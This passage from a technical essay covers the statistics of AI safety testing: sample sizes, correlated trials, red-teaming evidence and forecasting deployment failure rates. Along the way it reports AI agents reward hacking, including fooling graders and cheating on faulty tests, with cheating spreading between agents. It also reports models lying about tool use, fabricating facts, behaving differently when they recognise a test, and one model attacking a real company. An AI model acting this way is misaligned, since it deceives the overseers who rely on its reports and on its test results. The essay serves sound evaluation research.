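where the approximation holds for small rates. Kaur's figures for a halving are below. The last column is the ordinary demonstration test, which an agent with the higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time.

| Higher rate | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift | Demonstration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
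| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

AdvBench is therefore long enough for a tenfold shift in the odds at 1%, but not even for a twofold shift at 0.1%. The table also shows that "95% confidence" is weaker than it sounds when comparing two failure rates. After 299 clean prompts, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of only 4.5, because an agent with a 0.5% rate would also fail at least one of those prompts most of the time.

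Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With 100,000 independent prompts, a result with no failures can't shift the odds even twofold if the higher of the two failure rates being compared is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other evidence. That conclusion depends on the assumed budget, though, because ten times as many prompts could produce the same shift at rates ten times lower. A stricter grader can also help by counting borderline responses, which are more common than serious harm. The test then gives evidence about borderline responses, and someone still has to show how those relate to serious harm.

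### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If exactly one of the 520 prompts produces harm, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The table compares this with a clean sheet, again for a halving.

| Higher rate | Clean sheet shifts the odds by | One failure shifts the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards the lower rate | 6.8 towards the lower rate |
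| 0.5% | 3.7 towards the lower rate | 1.8 towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards the lower rate | 1.5 towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards the lower rate | 1.95 towards the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 1.003 towards the lower rate | 1.99 towards the higher rate |

When harm is very rare, both hypotheses predict a clean sheet, so seeing one tells us almost nothing. A single failure is nearly twice as likely under the higher rate, however rare harm is. The two results carry equal weight when the higher rate is about

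$$p^{\times} = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

or 0.133% for 520 prompts. Below that rate, one failure outweighs a clean sheet.

Kaur presents failure rates above the crossing as good news for benchmarks, because at 1% a test with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one. But at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis. An agent with a 1% failure rate would produce about 5 failures in 520 prompts, so even one is fewer than expected. One failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

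The discussion so far concerns how often an agent fails. One reproduced example is nearly enough to show that an agent can produce a certain harmful output at all, but no number of prompts that don't elicit the output can show that it can't.

### Prior odds and the cost of a wrong release

How small the likelihood ratio needs to be depends on what the decision-maker believed before the test and on what a mistake would cost. Let $O_0$ be the prior odds that the agent has the higher, unacceptable rate. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe agent divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the agent has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are below $1/L$. Those odds are $O_0\Lambda_0$, so the threshold is

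$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

Suppose a regulator considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts at even odds that the agent is safe. The odds must shift a hundredfold towards safety, which takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. If the regulator starts at 10 to 1 in favour of safety, a tenfold shift is enough, which takes 458 prompts at 1%. At 100 to 1 in favour, the formula requires no test. A sufficiently confident developer can therefore justify skipping the test, so the regulator shouldn't simply adopt the developer's prior odds.

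The sample size grows only with the logarithm of the cost ratio. Making a wrong release ten times as costly adds about 460 prompts for a 1% failure rate, however costly it was before.

### Tests that separate safe agents from unsafe ones

The number of trials matters so much above because each prompt barely distinguishes the two hypotheses. An expert who adapts an attack to the agent's replies may distinguish them much better. Kaur gives an example with invented figures, in which a red-teaming campaign gets harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds no harmful behaviour, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. Reaching the same ratio with fixed prompts takes about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. Two independent campaigns that both find nothing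 shift the odds towards acceptable by a factor of 81.

How strongly a failed campaign indicates that a model is acceptable depends on how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6, less than a single failed campaign does in the original example. If it succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, a failure would not change the odds. The usual "attack success rate" therefore doesn't show how much evidence a failed attack provides.

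An attack campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on earlier replies. Another trial requires starting again with a different attacker or random seed and no information from earlier campaigns.

To know that a campaign catches 90% of unsafe models, the evaluator has to run it on a positive control, a model known to have the problem. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A reported rate may also be imprecise. If campaigns succeed in 9 of 10 attempts on the positive control, the exact 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 56% to 99.7%. Assuming the 10% rate for acceptable models is known, one failed campaign could then raise the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of anywhere from 2 to about 360.

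The reference model may also be easier to catch than a real unsafe agent. A developer might train the reference model to misbehave openly, while the agent under test recognises evaluations and behaves well during them. The formula would then overstate the strength of the test's evidence. Estimating the success rate against acceptable models is even harder, since the evaluator first needs a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

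### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation does not use anything known about a car before it starts driving. A full Bayesian analysis can include such knowledge, but the assessor must specify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how to make conservative claims from such limited expert beliefs.

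Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to driverless cars. Suppose the engineering goal is a death rate of at most $\varepsilon$ per mile, the assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that the car meets it, and we want to claim a less demanding bound $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the true rate is below $p$ is at least

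$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal. It puts the rest only just above $p$, where a bad car is hardest to expose by driving. This is the same odds calculation as before, with $\varepsilon$ and $p$ as the two rates. Setting the formula equal to the required confidence $C$ and solving for small rates gives

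$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{C(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}\right].$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ at a hundredth of that. With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour and need to reach 19 to 1, so driving has to raise them by a factor of only 2.1. The first and fourth rows below are their results, and the others follow from the formula.

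| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Death-free miles for 95% confidence in the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out giving even odds that a car is safe enough would need about the 275 million miles that RAND calculated. Strong prior confidence cuts that distance by three-quarters, and weak confidence raises it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that starting with some confidence is realistic, since nobody would develop a car without extensive precautions.

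The same approach works for more modest targets. If a company is 90% confident that its coding agent's failure rate is at most 0.01%, it needs about 830 episodes without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The rule of three would require about 3,000.

The method can't support any bound below the engineering goal, however long the test. A single failure also greatly increases the testing required. In the 90% case, one death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the ordinary exact bound. Much of that increase comes from Zhao and colleagues' assumption, which has little to do with the test, that a good car's death rate could be as low as 1 in $10^{15}$ miles. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. If the lowest possible rate were the engineering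 goal itself, the required distance after one death would be about 500 million miles.

A prior is also conservative only for the question the assessor asked. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other can produce results that are too optimistic.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant and that each mile is independent of the others. Above all, it depends on having a good reason for the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could come from a simple safety system, separate from the learned driving software, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a language-model agent, a sandbox might provide that confidence. But in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the sandbox had internet access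 when it was supposed to have none, so a developer would need to check the sandbox before claiming 90% confidence in it.

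## Trials that are not independent

The sample sizes in the previous section assume independent trials, but evaluators often give a model the same prompt several times. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 300 malicious prompts, samples five responses to each and finds no events. Treating the 1,500 responses as independent gives an upper confidence bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2%. But if the agent always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the developer has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1%.

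Most agents fall in between, because their responses vary by chance but some prompts are much riskier than others. Paraphrases of one template are related too, since an agent that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Steps in an episode are related because each one starts from the files and beliefs that earlier steps left. Whole episodes can also be related, like the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company.

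### The design effect

A cluster is a group of related trials, such as the five responses to one prompt. The intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the trials in a cluster are. For events that either happen or don't,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that a response to prompt $i$ contains an event and $p$ is the average of these chances. If all prompts are equally risky, $\rho$ is 0. If each prompt either always or never causes an event, $\rho$ is 1. If a tenth of the prompts cause an event 20% of the time and the rest never do, $\rho$ is about 0.18.

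With $m$ trials per cluster, the event count has a larger variance than independent trials would give, by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

This factor is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Kish. The 1 is a trial's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the $m-1$ other trials in its cluster. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If $\rho$ is 0.5 in the developer's test, that is

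$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}500}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} = 500,$$

and the upper bound rises from 0.2% to 3/500, or 0.6%.

Sampling more responses to the same prompts soon stops helping. With 100 responses per prompt, the developer would have 30,000 responses but an effective sample size of only 594, and further responses to those prompts could never raise it above 600. Using 1,500 unrelated prompts once each would give an effective sample size of 1,500 with the same number of responses as the original test.

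A small correlation matters when clusters are large. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template and a $\rho$ of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. A set of 520 such prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, which raises the zero-event bound from about 0.6% to 2%.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect of clustering on three capability tests using Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times larger, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 questions translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one test's correction suits another.

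A $\rho$ of 0.5 is realistic for repeated attempts at a task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents run on the same questions up to 64 times. The paper treats a high value as good because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also means that each repeat adds less information when estimating a rate. One benchmark supplied 50 questions with 64 answers each. At a $\rho$ of 0.5, those 3,200 answers give about as much information as 98 independent ones. One of the paper's formulas nonetheless divides by the total number of answers, which would make the standard error nearly six times too small here. Miller warns against this kind of pooling.

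Those correlations describe success on fairly hard questions, and rare safety failures may cluster more or less. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares agent configurations, also warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks can make the correlation higher than it is in any single task. After a test with no events, $\rho$ cannot be estimated from the data, because every cluster has the same result. The developer has to use a value from a similar test that did have events, or assume that $\rho$ is 1 and report the bound of 1%.

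### The beta-binomial model

The effective sample size gets the variance of the event count right, but a zero-event bound depends on the probability of seeing no events, which is a different quantity. To calculate that probability, we need to know how risk varies between prompts. The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt's event probability comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Once a prompt's probability is fixed, the responses to it are independent. The average event rate and the correlation are

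$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1},$$

and the chance that $m$ responses to one prompt contain no events is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

For 300 prompts with five responses each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the model gives a 5% chance of seeing no events when the average rate is 0.44%. Its upper bound is therefore 0.44%, compared with 0.6% from the effective sample size. For the same $\rho$, the bound also depends on how risk is spread across prompts. If a few prompts cause an event half the time and the rest never do, the bound is about 0.52%. For rare events, no pattern with this $\rho$ gives a bound above about 0.6%, so using the effective sample size is cautious when there are no events and the value of $\rho$ is right.

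Kaur recommends reporting both the exact Clopper–Pearson interval on the actual counts and a beta-binomial interval, instead of putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. In simulations of small clustered tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only intervals from a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model covered the true rate as often as they should. The usual interval covered it too rarely, even after a correction for clustering. The simulations favoured the Bayesian method, because they generated data from the model it assumes.

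### Resampling by cluster

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a beta distribution can use the bootstrap, as long as it draws whole clusters. For the developer's test, each new sample would contain 300 prompts drawn at random with replacement, along with all five responses to each. Drawing individual responses would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, used this method to test whether models report tool failures. They gave six models 100 tasks under three sets of instructions and sampled two responses each time, for 3,600 responses. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. The rate was 0.8% when the instructions required separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action. Resampling by task gave a reduction of 21.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of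 16.2 to 28.0. If the responses had been independent, the interval would have been roughly 19.5 to 24.3, less than half as wide.

Clustering mattered so much because the rate of false claims varied widely between tasks. Among the first three models tested, it reached 85% on tasks that pressed the model to choose an answer, and was close to zero on three of the other four kinds of task. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the sample of tasks, but not from the sample of models, of which there were only six.

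Cluster methods work poorly with few clusters. Some medical trials randomise whole clinics or villages instead of individual patients, and *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (Hall, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median number of clusters in such trials may be as low as 12. Common methods need corrections when there are fewer than about 40 or 50 clusters. *GYROval* reports that tests with 11 to 20 clusters and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. A safety test with thousands of prompts built from 15 templates would be in that range. One remedy is to calculate a single rate for each cluster and compare those rates. Resampling clusters also fails when there are no events, for the same reason as the ordinary bootstrap.

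### Four flagged prompts for Claude 2

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which it released in 2023, shows what goes wrong when a developer mixes two units. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, and in four cases the response was rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported this as four harmful responses in more than 300 cases, which most readers would take to mean that about 1.2% of responses were harmful.

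But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. The card gives the number of flagged prompts, which is four, but not the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. If flagging required more than one, some of the other 324 prompts may also have produced harmful responses. According to the card, about half the sampled responses in one flagged case were affected, so the responses to that prompt were not identical.

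The rate per prompt is still informative. Four flagged prompts out of 328 give an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of similar prompts that would be flagged after five responses. A user who asks once would want the rate per response, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it. Kaur looked at nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found none that described how far the trials depended on one another.

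### When each attempt builds on the last

The design effect doesn't apply within an adaptive attack campaign, which still counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred linked probes.

Suppose ten attackers each run a separate campaign of 100 probes, and every probe fails. Counting probes gives an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%, on the chance that a probe succeeds, while counting campaigns gives an exact upper bound of 25.9% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Counting probes is just as misleading when attacks work. If every attacker succeeds on the hundredth probe and stops, the success rate is 1% per probe but 100% per campaign.

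Even without adaptation, a small chance per attempt can become a large one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} = 26\%.$$

Correlation lowers this figure because the successes are concentrated on a few vulnerable prompts. The table uses the beta-binomial model for repeated attempts with one prompt and keeps the average chance of success per attempt at 1%.

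| Correlation between attempts | Chance of at least one success in 30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 1% |

The gap widens with more attempts. After 300 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 95%, but with a correlation of 0.5 it is only about 6%. An attacker can avoid this by changing the request instead of repeating it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates the two cases. If every attempt uses a fresh, randomly chosen request, the independent formula applies and the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially, but if all attempts use one request, it shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses the beta-binomial model in the same way to predict whether a model will solve a reasoning question at least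 once in several tries.

A rate per attempt can't be compared with a rate per 30 attempts unless we know how correlated the attempts are. Suppose one developer reports that attacks succeed 1% of the time, and another that 10% of prompts succeed within 30 attempts. If the second developer's attempts were independent, its rate per attempt would be 0.35%, about a third of the first developer's. If they had a correlation of 0.5, its rate would be about 2.6%, and its agent would be easier to attack than the first developer's. Both developers would need to publish results for each attempt on each prompt, or agree on a number of attempts.

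### Events that spread between agents

Agents that work together can cause each other's failures, unlike clustered responses, which are alike because they share a prompt. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared a library of results. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes the trick spread, and the agents used it to get false solutions to the other 34 accepted. An evaluator could count 34 false solutions, but they all came from one discovery, so the count is little evidence of how often such discoveries happen.

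Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, $R$, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If $R$ is below 1 and the group is large, each original case leads to an average of $1/(1-R)$ cases, including itself. Suppose 0.1% of agents start cheating on their own and cheating spreads to other agents with an $R$ of 0.9, so that about 1% end up cheating. Halving $R$ would cut that to about 0.18%, but a test of isolated agents would not detect the improvement, because it would measure 0.1% both before and after.

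In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this kind of spread in 17 preregistered experiments. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The event was cheating, which the instructions forbade. For example, an agent could write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

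When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, but 33% cheated in the first round, when this record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they saw this sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The instructions therefore caused part of the increase that had seemed to come from teamwork.

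Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap could come from differences in how easy the problems were to cheat on, so the better evidence is an experiment in which Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
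| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When no cheats were visible, gpt-4.1 cheated about half as often as gpt-5.6-terra, but after one accepted cheat, it cheated much more often. A buyer choosing agents for a team could pick the wrong model by looking only at the rates measured with no cheats visible.

Catching cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

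Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If these cases are independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate is 3.5%. However, most of Vaid's experiments used 14 problems with six agents on each. If this one did too, it is more cautious to count problems than cases. Seeing no cheating on 14 problems gives an upper bound of 19% on the share of problems where at least one of six agents would cheat. Vaid also mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of developers may depend on the task.

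Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the presence of a cheater does not always lead to an outbreak.

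The study's total of 20,111 agents counts the same agent again in each round. The networks account for 9,167 of that total, but they contained only 2,292 agents, observed over four rounds. Only 12 trials can be used to answer questions about the shape of a network. Cheating reached 34% in randomly linked networks and 26% in tightly clustered ones, but Vaid acknowledges that the experiment had little power to detect this difference.

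These percentages won't carry over directly to ordinary work, because every problem had a test that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the rate rose from 7% to above 90% while the model weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. A rate measured on isolated agents at best estimates how often the first failure occurs. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work. Agents may also fail together without any contact. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misaligned behaviour could be correlated across copies of a model.

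For agents that will work in teams, each trial should be a whole team, started afresh with no memory shared between teams. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of 16-agent teams will have any cheating, an evaluator needs to run 299 teams (4,784 agents) and find no cheating in any of them. Running those 4,784 agents as one connected group would produce only one trial.

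## From test results to failure rates in use

Finding no cheating in 299 teams of agents puts no bound on cheating by teams that do other kinds of work. Likewise, the 0.1% upper bound for version C of the coding agent applies only to the kinds of tasks in its test. If 5% of customers' tasks involve changing a live database and the test included none of these, the event rate on those tasks could be anything up to 100%, so C's overall rate in use could be as high as 5.1%.

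Applying a test result to new inputs requires a linking assumption, a claim about how the test inputs relate to the real ones. The simplest assumption is that the test tasks are a random sample of real tasks. A less demanding one is that each type of task has the same event rate in the test as in use, even if the mix of types differs. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request in one test of malicious coding but not in a similar test with other prompts.

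### Matching the mix of tasks

The operational profile is the mix of tasks, users and conditions that an agent meets in use. If tasks of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of use and have an event rate $r_k$, the overall rate in use is

$$r_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k.$$

Test designers usually include a far larger share of risky tasks than customers assign, so the overall failure rate in a test can be very different from the rate in use. In this invented example, a company compares two versions of an agent on 10,000 episodes each.

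| Type of task | Test episodes | Share of use | Old version's event rate | New version's event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | 4,000 | 80% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Installing software | 3,000 | 18% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Changing live systems | 3,000 | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Whole test | 10,000 | | 0.68% | 0.27% |
| Reweighted to match use | | | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The new version has 60% fewer events in the test, but it would have about 43% more in use, because it is worse at the routine work that makes up most of the profile. It could still have fewer events for a customer with a different profile. For an operations team with half its tasks on live systems, 30% on installing software and 20% on editing files, the rate falls from 1.07% to 0.34%, a reduction of 68%.

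Reweighting also changes how much each event affects the precision of the estimated rate. Editing files produced only 2 of the old version's 68 events, but those 2 account for about three-quarters of the variance in its reweighted rate. A test built mostly from risky tasks therefore gives an imprecise estimate of the overall rate in ordinary use, even after reweighting.

### Replaying real conversations

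Reweighting corrects only for differences that the evaluator has recorded. If customers' file-editing tasks are longer or messier than the ones in the test, the rates in the table don't apply to them, no matter how they are weighted. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids much of this problem by taking its inputs from real use.

Williams and colleagues start with people's conversations with an older model. They pick user messages uniformly at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour) labels only that reply. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with their forecasts.

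The study covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore apply to the remaining traffic, which doesn't quite cover even ChatGPT's full operational profile.

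For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance. They filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The researchers had copied one GPT-5.2 rate wrongly, which favoured their method, and the p-value was 0.20 before they corrected their inputs.

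They also predicted that the simulation would beat Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but this analysis also includes a correction made after the outcomes were known, so Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmation. Finally, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. An audit of roughly 700,000 conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

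The table gives six of the 20 categories, in events per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

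The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly, while the naive forecast missed it completely. But the scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lies about tools. Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation's forecast for it was 21 times too low, the largest error in the study, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

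The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model produced extremist content on that set. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change this much, so the results over all 27 cases are a fairer guide to how far a developer can trust the next prediction. The simulation was right in 20 of those cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

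OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that happens once in 500 replies from one that happens once in 50,000, but usually not to confirm a 30% reduction.

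### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The users in these conversations were writing to the same model, so any gap between the simulated and real rates has to come from the simulation. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error, from using conversations with GPT-5.2, would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the gap came from a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

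Tools are harder to reproduce in a test. A coding agent's behaviour depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model compared a real and an imitated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

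The comparison with real conversations doesn't test the graders, because the forecast and the outcome both come from them. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after the release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both half the true one. The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't capture harm that builds up over several exchanges.

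In a related study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when the test inputs come from a different profile. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat through newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real traffic. WildChat is a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people used older models and mostly had short chats. The predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average, which is surprisingly good for data that old. But for six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outside auditor could use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot misbehaves, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about a coding agent.

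### Agents that recognise a test

Even a perfectly matched set of tasks can give the wrong rate if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share $d$ of trials as tests. Its event rate is $r_T$ on the trials it recognises and $r_N$ on the others, so the overall rate is

$$r = d\,r_T + (1-d)\,r_N.$$

Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested and otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time. If it recognises 99% of test trials, the test will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.01%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate in use will be 0.95%, which is 95 times higher. Running more trials is an inefficient way to fix this, because the agent recognises most of them. If 3,000 trials show no misbehaviour, only about 30 of them would have gone unrecognised, so the upper bound on $r_N$, the misbehaviour rate when the agent doesn't think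 it is being tested, is about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 unrecognised trials would give.

These recognition rates are realistic. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of standard evaluations, including tests of mathematics and coding. Its reasoning relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, people were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

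Everything in the simulated conversations except the last reply was real, so it isn't surprising that they looked real. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not think about it unprompted. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being under an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. The 99% figure therefore measures what the model could detect, and probably overstates how often detection affected its behaviour.

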